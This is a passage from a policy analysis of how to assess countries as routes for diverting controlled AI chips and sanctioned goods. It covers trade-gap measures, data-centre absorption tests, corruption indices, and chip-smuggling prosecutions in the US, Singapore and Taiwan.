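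About half of the abnormal exports never reached their declared destinations. Exporters declared goods for Armenia or Kazakhstan, but the goods entered Russia on the way and nobody recorded them leaving. More than $2 billion of trade went missing this way in each of 2022 and 2023. Counting cases by declared destination would therefore be a mistake, because Armenian customs officials, for example, would be blamed for goods that never reached them.

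Neutral neighbours outside the customs union had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Their recorded imports of sanctioned goods fell short by about 6 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the three members. Chupilkin and colleagues think this is probably because a border post records whether goods bound for these countries have left the union. This is among the few findings in the literature that concern enforcement rather than exposure. It suggests that an assessor should ask whether anyone checks that goods in transit have left by the border named in their papers.

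The European Union restricted the transit of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia in February 2023. Missing trade in these goods then fell somewhat relative to missing trade in other goods. The restriction may not explain all of the decline, since intermediaries also faced a growing threat of American sanctions at that time.

Rerouting through the three countries replaced only about a tenth of the direct European exports that Russia had lost. Increased sales by China and Turkey, which had not joined the sanctions, did more to fill the gap. Other work confirms the surge but measures it less carefully. Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged the growth in exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus too large for local demand to explain. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that exports of European and American goods to Kyrgyzstan rose almost sevenfold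 above their earlier trend in 2022 and 2023. Over the first two years of the war, Turkey's imports of such goods rose by $55.5 billion, the United Arab Emirates' by $35.6 billion and Kazakhstan's by $10.4 billion. Kyrgyzstan would rank far above Turkey by growth rate but below it by dollar value. Both measures mix sanctioned goods with ordinary trade, which matters most for large economies such as Turkey's.

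Transshipment history is a better predictor of diversion once a route exists. According to bne IntelliNews, a news service covering the region, a report found that shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, three years after the first surge and despite Western pressure. Past diversion through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan therefore predicted further diversion, at least while the border with Russia stayed open.

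### The Khan network

Nuclear smugglers used Malaysia and Dubai much earlier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In a speech in February 2004, President George W. Bush said that Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir had used a computer company in Dubai as a front and ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The factory shipped the parts to Dubai, where they went onto a German-owned ship bound for Libya. American and British intelligence had followed the shipment, and German and Italian authorities stopped the ship in October 2003. Malaysian police later said that the factory had believed it was making parts for the oil and gas industry.

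Little connects the Khan case to Malaysia's reappearance in the chip trade two decades later. In Khan's time, Malaysia exported parts made in a workshop there, whereas its role in the chip trade depends on data centres, many of them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. AMRO, an organisation that monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia, attributes their rapid growth partly to Singapore's pause on approvals for large data centres between 2019 and 2022 (*Data Center Boom in Malaysia*, 2026). Malaysia also had no strategic trade law when the parts left, but it has had one since 2011. The Khan case is therefore evidence about a legal gap that Malaysia has since narrowed.

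The Khan network also bought from suppliers in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa. A 2022 forecast of chip diversion based on the Khan case would have had to list these countries along with Malaysia. Judging that forecast only by Malaysia, which did reappear in chip diversion, makes it look far more accurate than it was.

### How chip routes have moved

Malaysia's history as a chip hub is short. Taiwan exported $3.4 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Thailand's record changed even faster. The chips in the Janford Realtor case allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025, Fortune reports. In May 2026 American authorities flagged a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme for allegedly helping to divert billions of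 dollars' worth of servers. Gerald Mako, who describes the case in the Fulcrum commentary *The US-China AI Chip War*, considers Thailand more exposed than Malaysia and thinks many governments in the region lack institutional capacity more than political will.

The evidence on Vietnam and India consists mostly of small consignments. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found that Etron Vietnam Technologies sent 24 A100 chips to a Hong Kong company in July and October 2024, as part of six shipments worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) also lists Vietnam and India among the routes in its shipment records. Law's *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (2024) cites a Bloomberg investigation of Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company that allegedly obtained chips mainly from Malaysia and sent them to Russia.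 A record of that route listing only the last transit country, India, would miss Malaysia.

Many of these routes end in Hong Kong, but its history adds little to a forecast because US rules already treat a sale there much like a sale to mainland China. Singapore's place on the same routes can be incidental. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, describes 60 circuit boards, each able to hold up to eight H100 chips, that a company called Hao Global bought from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. A courier collected them in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Lenovo's compliance staff had heard that the buyer was in the United States. Singapore may have been involved only because the cargo changed planes there, though its officers still had a chance to stop the boards.

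When one hub tightens its controls, diverters can move to another. This displacement causes a country's history to lag behind its current risk. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that sellers who had used Southeast Asia now buy chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and send them through Hong Kong. The practice began in late 2025 and grew as Washington tightened controls on Southeast Asia. An assessor relying on past cases would have had little reason to look at Denmark.

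A larger network may not need new partners. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms, spread across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on its trade blacklist. Companies in three countries with common owners could presumably shift an order from one to another easily.

Displacement to other routes can cancel much of a hub's improvement in enforcement and make its record look worse. Suppose diverters try to move 10,000 chips a year through a hub that stops 10 per cent of them, so 9,000 get out. If the hub began stopping 50 per cent and nobody changed route, only 5,000 would get out. But if half of the traffic moves to a neighbour that stops only 5 per cent, 2,500 chips get out through the hub and 4,750 through the neighbour. The total falls by 1,750 instead of 4,000. The hub also seizes 2,500 chips while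 the neighbour seizes 250, so a count of seized chips makes the hub look ten times worse, although almost twice as many chips get out through the neighbour.

Traders told the Financial Times that the new European routes were less reliable and had less capacity than the Southeast Asian ones, and that they mostly carried single chips, which buyers in China must build into working systems. The Southeast Asian routes had carried whole servers for training. Prices of some high-end chips in China doubled in six months, and the price of one powerful graphics card rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months. Prices would be expected to rise if the new routes replaced only part of the old supply. But demand was also growing, and Beijing had discouraged purchases of the Nvidia H200s that Washington had allowed, so one can't infer from prices how much of the trade moved.

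### Can the data centres house the imports?

Where a record of past cases lags, an assessor can ask whether a country has anywhere to put the chips it imports. A chip that runs in a data centre needs power, so the data centres' capacity sets a limit on how many can be in use:

chips the data centres can run = power available × share used for AI ÷ power per chip

A country fails this absorption test if it has imported more chips than its data centres can run. Suppose a country has 20 megawatts of data centres, all used for AI, and has imported 100,000 H100e that need about 0.8 kilowatts each. The data centres can run about 25,000 H100e, so at least 75,000 are unused or have gone abroad.

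Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a Johor site with an estimated 584,000 H100e on 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or 0.81 kilowatts per H100e. The estimate assumes a mix of H100 and newer B300 chips. Older chips need more power for the same computing, and an eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

Malaysia's reported data-centre capacity is 1.4 gigawatts. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* cites the property company Knight Frank's figure of 1,110 megawatts for Johor's live capacity. AMRO puts Johor's share of the national total at around 80 per cent, which implies a similar national total of about 1,390 megawatts. A capacity of 1.4 gigawatts could run about 1.73 million H100e at 0.81 kilowatts each if the data centres did nothing else.

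According to Taiwanese figures, Malaysia imported $11.3 billion of graphics processors from Taiwan between January 2024 and April 2025. At $17,700 to $25,000 per H100e, the prices used earlier to convert the trade gap, that is roughly 450,000 to 640,000 H100e.

| Share of power used for AI chips | H100e the data centres can run | Imports as a share of that number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,730,000 | 26–37% |
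| 50% | 860,000 | 52–74% |
| 25% | 430,000 | 105–148% |

Malaysia passes this test unless AI uses well under half of its data-centre power. The DayOne site alone could hold about as many chips as arrived in those sixteen months.

However, the import figures end in April 2025, while the 1.4 gigawatts is for late 2026, and this mismatch can change the result. AMRO puts capacity at the end of 2025 at 0.86 to 1 gigawatt, and the imports would take up 37 to 60 per cent of that even if all of it went to AI. If imports had continued at the pace of early 2025 until October 2026, the total would be 1.6 to 2.3 million H100e, or 93 to 132 per cent of what 1.4 gigawatts can run. That pace was probably exceptional, since Tom's Hardware reported that buyers were rushing to beat an American rule due in May 2025. Still, an assessor without import figures for the past year can't say with confidence whether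 Malaysia passes.

The test should use data centre capacity that is already running, because some published figures are so high that a country could not fail. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum energy demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to Mustaffa. That is enough to power 29 million H100e, far more than anyone has sent there, so the figure presumably includes electricity for sites that operators have yet to build or fill. A source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia may never come into use. Forecasts also include capacity that is not yet running. Bernama's *Malaysia's Data Centre Boom Tests Net-Zero Ambitions* reports that the property consultancy JLL expected Malaysia to have 2,055 megawatts by the end of 2026.

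A country can also pass this test easily while smugglers take chips out of it. Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 111,000 H100e, would need 90 megawatts, or 6 per cent of Malaysia's capacity. The whole gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, 52,000 to 180,000 H100e, would need 42 to 146 megawatts. AMRO's low and high estimates of capacity for 2025 differ by 140 megawatts, about as much power as all the diverted chips the assessor hopes to detect would need.

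Spare space also does not prove that chips are in it. In the Malaysian case investigated by The Information, the broker rented space that held the chips for only weeks. Diverters would find empty space easiest to rent in cities such as Bangkok, where Knight Frank puts vacancy at 23.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent in Johor. Passing the absorption test is therefore weak evidence that chips have not been diverted. Failing it is strong evidence that chips are going somewhere else, although they may be in a warehouse or have left lawfully.

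### A better measure

A more useful measure combines growth in imports that local demand can't explain with growth in exports of the same goods to restricted destinations. A country that is building data centres will show rising imports without rising exports. A country that makes servers may sell more of them to China without importing more finished servers. Transshipment should raise both, so the smaller of the two increases gives a rough estimate:

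likely transshipment = the smaller of (growth in imports − growth in local use) and (growth in exports to restricted destinations)

Suppose imports of controlled chips rise by 100,000 in a year, local data centres install 70,000 more than the year before, and exports to China and Hong Kong rise by 20,000. That leaves 30,000 unexplained imports. The growth in exports matches 20,000 of them, and the other 10,000 need a separate explanation, such as stockpiling.

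The assessor should use trade records from the countries at each end of the route, where a smuggler has the least reason to lie. Suppliers' export records would include the European goods that went missing on the way to Armenia, but Armenia's import records omit them. For exports to China, Chinese import records are probably better than the hub's export records, for the same reasons that mirror statistics are useful. As with a trade gap, the assessor should compare controlled goods with similar uncontrolled ones.

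The period should be short, perhaps the past twelve months, since the routes to Russia formed in under four months. The result, like a leakage rate, still doesn't measure enforcement directly. An assessor can learn about enforcement by checking whether, after a country changes its rules, trade in the affected goods falls more than trade in similar goods, as with the European transit restrictions. A fall that also appears in neighbouring countries probably has another cause.

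TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that the manufacturer halted shipments in November while it worked out how to comply with the new American rule. If the halt lasts, diversion through all four countries could fall without any change in their customs services. Servers that had already arrived could still leave. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reports that the reseller claimed to have servers ready to ship to Russia. This doesn't show that any were delivered, but sales from existing stock would appear as exports with no matching growth in imports. For a country that has recently lost its supply, the assessor should therefore compare exports with total imports over the previous two or three years.

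## Corruption indices

A country's record as a smuggling route mostly reflects its exposure. Corruption indices may offer some evidence about its officials, which matters because an officer who takes bribes may release a server that an honest officer would hold. Two of the best known, from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International and the World Bank, summarise opinions about the whole public sector, of which customs is a small part. The indices are free, come out every year and cover nearly every country, including those whose customs services publish nothing.

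### Transparency International's index

The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) runs from 0, for a public sector seen as highly corrupt, to 100, for a very clean one. Transparency International compiles it from 13 outside sources, listed in its *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025*, and does no polling of its own. The sources include development banks' ratings, commercial risk ratings and surveys of executives. A country needs ratings from at least three of them, and its score is their simple average after conversion to a common scale, according to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*. That scale uses the global mean and standard deviation from 2012, so scores are comparable only from that year on, as Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* explains.

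Most of the opinions behind corruption indices come from executives and country experts, and the two groups can differ a good deal. In Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*, the United Arab Emirates scores 69. Two of its eight sources are executive surveys, from the business school IMD and the World Economic Forum, with scores of 87 and 78. The other six average 64. Executives of established firms may find customs quick and honest but not know how a broker gets a server out of a free zone.

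Transparency International also publishes a standard error for each country, based on how far the sources disagree. Singapore's nine ratings range from 73 to 99, and the usual formula gives their average a standard error of 2.63. The published figure is 1.52, which results from treating the index's 13 sources as the entire population of possible opinions. A country rated by all 13 would therefore have a standard error of zero, however much they disagreed. An assessor who regards the 13 as a sample should use the larger figure, which gives Singapore a 90 per cent margin of error of about 4.3 points instead of 2.5.

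### The World Bank's indicator

Control of corruption is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe how the World Bank builds all six from 35 sources, of which 14 are surveys of firms or households and 21 are expert assessments. About two dozen feed the corruption indicator. The statistical model treats each source as a noisy reading of a true level that nobody can observe:

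source's score = α + β × (true level + error)

The constants α and β correct for sources that score generously or use only part of their scale. The model then gives more weight to sources with smaller errors:

weight = (1 ÷ source's error variance) ÷ (1 + sum of 1 ÷ error variance over all sources)

If two sources cover a country, with error variances of 0.25 and 1, their weights are 4/6 and 1/6, and the remaining 1/6 pulls the estimate towards the global average. The 90 per cent margin of error is then ±0.67, on a scale that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. Unlike Transparency International's error, this margin depends on which sources cover the country, not on whether they agree. It is too narrow if experts share a mistaken impression, for instance because they read the same newspapers.

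Since December 2025 the World Bank has also converted the estimates to a scale from 0 to 100. Singapore scores 87.69 and ranks fifth of 215, according to *Worldwide Governance Indicators*, a page from its anti-corruption agency, CPIB. Hong Kong's agency, ICAC, still uses the older scale in *Hong Kong has been consistently ranked as one of the least corrupt*, which gives a score of 1.63 and a rank of 15th of 213. The two places' scores and ranks are not directly comparable because the World Bank changed its sources and model between the two editions. Across the six indicators, slightly more than 60 per cent of country pairs differ by more than their margins of error in 2024, so an assessor cannot rank the rest with confidence.

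Agreement between the two indices is not independent confirmation, because 11 of Transparency International's 13 sources also feed the World Bank's indicator. One exception is Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, which the World Bank dropped in 2025 because its ratings were designed for studying countries in depth, not for comparing them. The consultancy gives Thailand 45, ten points above the highest of the country's other eight ratings.

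Both indices also change slowly. Some ratings in the 2025 CPI date from 2023 or 2024. Jiang and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2024 only about 7 per cent of economies improved by more than the margin of error on a typical indicator, and about 6 per cent declined. Sanctioned goods were reaching Russia by new routes within four months of the 2022 sanctions, and a customs service could also improve or deteriorate long before its country's score changed.

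### Diversion with and without bribes

A bribed officer can lower several components of the interdiction probability at once. A corrupt licensing official can do more damage by selling a genuine export permit, because honest officers at the airport will then let the shipment through. A firm may also have protection from a minister or a powerful family, in which case it does not need to bribe officers, because they know that holding its cargo would end their careers.

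Chip smugglers can afford to bribe officials. A server that costs $400,000 and sells in China for 1.5 to 2 times as much yields a gross profit of $200,000 to $400,000, and a tenth of that might tempt an officer even in a country where people rarely pay bribes for everyday services. A bribe at the airport is less likely in a country with a good national corruption score, but it is still possible.

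Many schemes don't require a corrupt official. False papers can deceive an honest officer, and a shell company can hide who owns it. Brokered sales and transfers within a country may never go through local customs. The replicas in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to fool inspectors.

The corrupt person may also be a private employee, such as a salesperson who ignores an implausible order or a data-centre manager who lets someone remove servers. The CPI excludes private-sector corruption, according to *Asia-Pacific 2024 Anti-Corruption Rankings*, an article by the law firm Steptoe. That is a serious omission when staff at distributors, forwarders and data centres know far more about the chips than government officials do.

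Ending bribery might also achieve little on its own. In the earlier worked example, it would stop only 480 more of the 20,000 chips even if bribes caused every failure to act. The gain would be much larger if bribes also explained why officers saw and recognised so little, but an index score cannot show whether that is the case.

Research on customs evasion also suggests that the corruption that matters may be outside the hub. The evasion of Chinese tariffs through Hong Kong depended on mainland officials, so a rating of Hong Kong's officials would have been irrelevant. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, the three countries that sanctioned goods passed through on the way to Russia, have 2025 CPI scores of 46, 38 and 26, so a corruption score would not have singled them out.

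### Scores and allegations side by side

The table lists the latest CPI scores beside what prosecutors, researchers and journalists have alleged or recorded. The margins of error come from the published standard errors, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

| Country or territory | CPI 2025 (100 = very clean) | 90% margin | Alleged or recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 84 | ±2.5 | Fraud charges in cases reportedly linked to Nvidia chips; 50,000 unexplained chips at Megaspeed |
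| Hong Kong | 76 | ±4.0 | Destination of many smuggled consignments |
| United Arab Emirates | 69 | ±3.7 | Dubai front company in the Khan nuclear network; jump in imports of Western goods after the sanctions on Russia |
| Taiwan | 68 | ±2.8 | False customer location in the Gatekeeper case |
| Malaysia | 52 | ±2.1 | $3.2 billion gap in server trade with China; two airport seizures in 2026 |
| Vietnam | 41 | ±2.8 | Small consignments sent to Hong Kong |
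| India | 39 | ±2.4 | Drug company's alleged shipments to Russia |
| Thailand | 33 | ±1.6 | Bangkok company that allegedly helped to divert billions of dollars of servers |

The largest diversion allegations involve high-scoring Singapore and Hong Kong as well as low-scoring Thailand, which suggests that corruption is not the main cause. The known consignments through India and Vietnam are small, although both countries score well below Malaysia. Scores also vary widely among the five countries to which BIS extended its licence requirement in November 2026: Singapore 84, Malaysia 52, Brazil 35, Indonesia 34 and Thailand 33.

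Bribery may still increase the share of chips that are diverted. Clean, well-run hubs have more chips to divert and may also uncover more cases, and either effect could hide the link. But the table shows that a good score is not evidence that little diversion passes through a country.

Small differences between scores mean little. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan are effectively tied, and so are Vietnam and India. India scores six points higher than Thailand, but four of the nine sources that rate both countries give Thailand an equal or higher score.

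### The Arms Sales Risk Index

The Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, already uses the CPI to judge whether goods might end up in the wrong hands. Cohen and Thrall (2023), in *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index*, score countries on the risk that American weapons sold to them will be stolen, resold or misused. They reason that corruption makes it more likely that weapons will reach unintended customers. They combine the CPI with five other indices, which cover state fragility, political freedom, freedom of expression, terrorism and armed conflict. They put all six on one scale, using

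normalised score = 100 × (country's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

and take the plain average, with higher numbers meaning more risk.

Corruption therefore makes up a sixth of the result. The 2025 CPI scores run from 9 to 89, so a 30-point gap becomes 37.5 points on the normalised scale and about 6 in the final average. The United Arab Emirates and India are currently 30 points apart on the CPI, but both had a risk score of 57 for 2021. Taiwan scored 14, Singapore 32, Malaysia 38, Vietnam 51 and Thailand 63, against a world average of 45. The index has no score for Hong Kong. Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have nearly the same corruption score today, so most of the 43-point gap between their risk scores presumably comes from the other five indices.

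Some of those scores have little to do with customs. Kuwait's conflict score fell from 100 to 1 after it stopped supporting the Saudi war in Yemen, but that change is not evidence of whether its customs officers could find a server in a cargo shed.

Cohen and Thrall's published study does not validate the index against diversion. They chose six factors that the literature or logic tied to bad outcomes, and weighted them equally because they had no empirical or theoretical reason to do otherwise. They don't claim to predict specific outcomes precisely. They did test whether countries that buy more American weapons become less risky, and found little evidence that they do. Testing whether weapons go missing more often in countries with high scores would require a count of lost or resold weapons for each buyer, divided by the number sold, with similar scrutiny of every buyer.

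The example of Afghanistan, one of the riskiest countries in the index, is consistent with the scores but offers no particular support for using corruption to predict diversion. The Taliban obtained at least $7.2 billion of American equipment because the government collapsed.

Even a validated arms index might not apply to chips. When a foreign army buys weapons, officials hold them and can resell them, so corrupt officials can divert the weapons directly. Private companies buy most AI chips, and the role of officials is usually limited to stopping the chips from leaving the country.

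### Narrower measures

Bribery at customs is more relevant to an assessor than corruption in general. The World Bank's *Control of Corruption (CC)* lists every question behind its indicator, and only one mentions cross-border trade, a World Economic Forum survey question that asks executives about irregular payments in exports and imports. The World Bank averages it with six other questions from the same survey, on topics such as court rulings and public contracts. If ten equally precise sources cover a country, the customs question carries about 1.4 per cent of the weight, so even extreme corruption at customs could lower the country's overall score very little.

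The World Bank advises users to look at the individual questions, and describes the combined scores as "often too coarse" to guide specific reforms. The customs question is a better choice than either index, but it still mixes imports with exports. Executives mostly encounter border corruption when an officer demands money to release lawful goods, which they have good reason to report. When a smuggler bribes an officer to let an illegal shipment through, both benefit, so neither is likely to report it. In a survey of 500 firms, one firm that had diverted chips and answered honestly would change the result by only 0.2 percentage points.

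The World Bank's own surveys ask firms how often companies face requests for bribes, which is closer to experience than a general impression of the government, but they have the same bias towards bribes that firms resent. Household surveys are less relevant to chip controls. Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer, for example, asks whether people have paid bribes to schools, hospitals, utilities, the police, the courts or the offices that issue identity documents.

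Companies also use the TRACE Bribery Risk Matrix, which scores the risk that a business will face demands for bribes. Steptoe found that the matrix and the CPI sometimes moved in different directions, including for Singapore and Vietnam. Cambodia lost a point on the CPI and kept its rank, but improved by 6 points and 14 places on the matrix. A one-year change on either index is therefore weak evidence that officials have become more or less honest.

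Administrative records might be more informative than corruption indices about the airport that chips pass through. An assessor can check how many customs officers the state has disciplined or prosecuted for bribery, whether one officer can release a suspicious consignment alone, and whether the computer system records who released it. Many prosecutions can reflect either widespread bribery or a serious effort against it, so the safeguards on releasing consignments are easier to interpret than the number of cases.

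### Where a general index helps

Corruption scores add little to the assessment of Singapore and Hong Kong. They suggest that officers there are less likely to take bribes, but the alleged schemes rely mostly on front companies, false papers and gaps in the law. Laos's score of 34 also adds little, because few chips arrive there for a corrupt officer to release.

The index is most useful for a country that imports many chips, has a law that covers them and has officers who can recognise them, because the remaining doubt is whether the officers will act. Malaysia nearly fits this description. Its score of 52 suggests that bribery is still a real possibility, though the two airport seizures are better evidence of how its officers behave than any survey. Thailand's score of 33 is a greater concern, and the 19-point gap is far larger than the margins of error. If Thailand adopted a permit like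 Malaysia's, an assessor would have good reason to expect weaker enforcement until Thai customs had held some shipments.

Comparing a country with others at a similar income can make a low corruption score a more useful warning, because richer countries tend to score better and probably also buy more chips. MCC, an American foreign aid agency, does this by subtracting the median score of a country's income group from its World Bank score. For fiscal year 2026, the median for countries with an income per person of $2,156 to $4,495 was −0.57. A country in that group with a score of −0.40 is below the world average but better than most of its peers. A score of −1.00 is worse than the country's income would suggest, which gives an assessor a reason to examine the safeguards at its main airport before relying on its permits.

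## Past enforcement cases and cooperation with foreign investigators

Enforcement cases are evidence of what officials have done, whereas corruption indices record opinions about them. A government that has traced a smuggling scheme and charged the people behind it has some capacity to enforce controls. But the number of cases also depends on how much smuggling there is to find, so a long list can reflect good policing, heavy smuggling or both.

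### Why the number of cases misleads

On average, the number of known cases is the number of schemes multiplied by the detection rate:

known cases = schemes × detection rate

Two prosecutions imply 2.5 smuggling schemes if investigators detect 80 per cent of them, and 20 if they detect 10 per cent. If a country goes from two cases a year to six, smuggling may have tripled, or investigators may have become three times as good at finding it.

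Chance makes small counts even harder to interpret. With a detection rate of 25 per cent, two cases suggest about eight schemes, but any number from two to about 26 is plausible. Having no cases is also weak evidence that there are no schemes, unless the detection rate is high. If investigators have a 10 per cent chance of finding each of five schemes, there is a 59 per cent chance that they find none. If they have an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that they find none falls to 0.03 per cent.

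The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, and calls this an "extremely strong track record". Without an estimate of how many schemes investigators missed, these cases are not enough to judge whether US enforcement is strong or the controls are easy to evade.

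If customs or the police found a smuggling scheme themselves, they can detect at least some diversion. If they acted on a foreign tip or a newspaper story, the case is evidence only that they respond. The longer they take to act after the first illegal shipment, the more consignments a repeat smuggler can move. A conviction is stronger evidence than an arrest because a court has tested the prosecutors' account. An assessor should also compare the penalty with the profit, since a smuggler can treat a small fine as a business cost.

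### American prosecutions

The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment, which the Justice Department unsealed on 19 March 2026, charges three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to supply Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. At the time, two of them were in custody and the third was a fugitive. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

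The indictment is good evidence that American investigators can reconstruct a complicated scheme, but it came up to two years after the alleged shipments began. It is weaker evidence about enforcement in the Southeast Asian country where the alleged front company operated, because American investigators can demand records from an American manufacturer, while officials in that country may have seen only an ordinary import followed by a falsely described export.

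A smaller case shows why an assessor should also ask who stopped the goods. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly began working together in May 2023. That October, one of them placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which allegedly needed a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say the group invented buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks blocked the order, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. The arrests came in March 2026, 29 months after the first order. The case adds one to the American total of enforcement cases, but a private company prevented the diversion, and Thai officials never had a chance to act.

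David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such investigations, told Fortune that most take years to develop. A rise in indictments in 2026 is therefore mainly evidence about smuggling and the number of investigators at work from 2023 to 2025.

American penalties can exceed the value of the goods. Applied Materials' $252 million settlement was for shipping $126 million of machinery to China through a Korean subsidiary. If a chip smuggler were also fined twice the value of the goods, smuggling would become unprofitable once the chance of being caught and fined passed 14 to 25 per cent, depending on the resale price. Under Singapore's maximum fine, the threshold would be 11 to 20 per cent. But a shell company with no assets can close without paying, so only a manufacturer or an established dealer has much reason to fear such a fine.

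### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore has no permit requirement written for AI chips, so its prosecutors have relied on fraud law. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that, between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they bought. Preliminary investigations found that companies in Singapore had received servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, and exported them to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025, a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies in July 2026.

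Sources differ on how the case began. The home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the police had acted on an anonymous tip that did not come from any country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The case came to light after an American inquiry into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through other countries, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). Both could be true if the American inquiry prompted the tip. Either way, Singapore's routine screening of shipments does not seem to have uncovered the scheme, but the police were willing to investigate without a request from Washington.

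On 13 November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. The police say the defendant had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If the courts accept this argument, it would close part of a gap in Singapore's law, because someone who buys a server from a dealer may never have lied to the manufacturer but can still commit an offence by acquiring criminal proceeds.

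Each of these charges carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. The maximum fines on all 41 charges would total S$20.5 million, or about US$17,000 per server. If each server cost US$250,000 and sold in China for 1.5 times as much, the fines would equal about 14 per cent of the US$125,000 profit. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from prison and confiscation. The police have already barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

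By mid-November 2026, 21 months after the first charges, Singapore had charged five people and six companies, and the authorities had reported no convictions. The case is good evidence that Singapore will investigate and charge people, but not yet that its courts will convict them.

### Taiwan's raids

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung moved faster once their investigation became public. At the end of June 2026 they raided Super Micro's local office and two other companies, expanding what Constantin calls the island's first crackdown on AI chip smuggling (*Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens*, 2026). A person quoted by ChinaTechNews said the investigation concerned falsified documents and breach of trust (*Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe*, 2026). On 24 July investigators searched the home and workplace of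 a suspect whom local media identified as an Nvidia employee (AsiaOne, *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says*, 2026). A month later, prosecutors charged nine people (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

Super Micro says it gave the Taiwanese authorities information for several months before the raids, and that this cooperation led to the arrests of its staff. If so, charges followed the raids quickly partly because the company, which held the sales records, had helped the investigators. It is unclear what first alerted the prosecutors.

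They allege that 74 servers with Nvidia B300 chips reached China and that another 56 never left Taiwan. The 56 are 43 per cent of the total, but that is not an estimate of how likely Taiwan is to stop a smuggled shipment, because it covers a single network that investigators had already found and leaves out every scheme they missed.

Sixteen servers allegedly went straight from Taiwan to China, fifty through Indonesia, and eight through Japan, where some defendants had set up a company, and then Hong Kong. Taiwanese export officers had a chance to stop the sixteen sent directly. The reports mention no Indonesian investigation. A list of prosecutions by country would therefore count this case against Taiwan, which uncovered the scheme, and leave Indonesia with a clean record, although most of the diverted servers passed through it.

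Company checks also failed in this case. According to a document from the prosecutors, Nvidia's sales of high-end AI servers require strict review, and staff must visit any client buying more than eight. The prosecutors say that an Nvidia manager authorised the release of the chips, and that some defendants created fake websites and supplied false information.

Focus Taiwan's *中国に転売禁止のサーバーを転売 エヌビディア社員ら8人を起訴＝基隆地検／台湾* (2026) gives the number of people charged as eight rather than nine, and the alleged illegal profit as more than NT$600 million, or about NT$8 million (roughly US$250,000) per server. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants. The fraud offences in Singapore carry up to 20 years.

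### End-use checks and governments that block them

American officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect a server abroad. BIS picks the company or shipment and arranges the end-use check with that government. If officials can't confirm that the company is genuine, BIS can restrict its future purchases.

On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the first chip controls, BIS set out a policy for governments that prevent its end-use checks. If a government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, exporters cannot use licence exceptions for it and must get a signed statement from it before sending controlled goods that need no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Exporters then need a licence that BIS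 will probably refuse.

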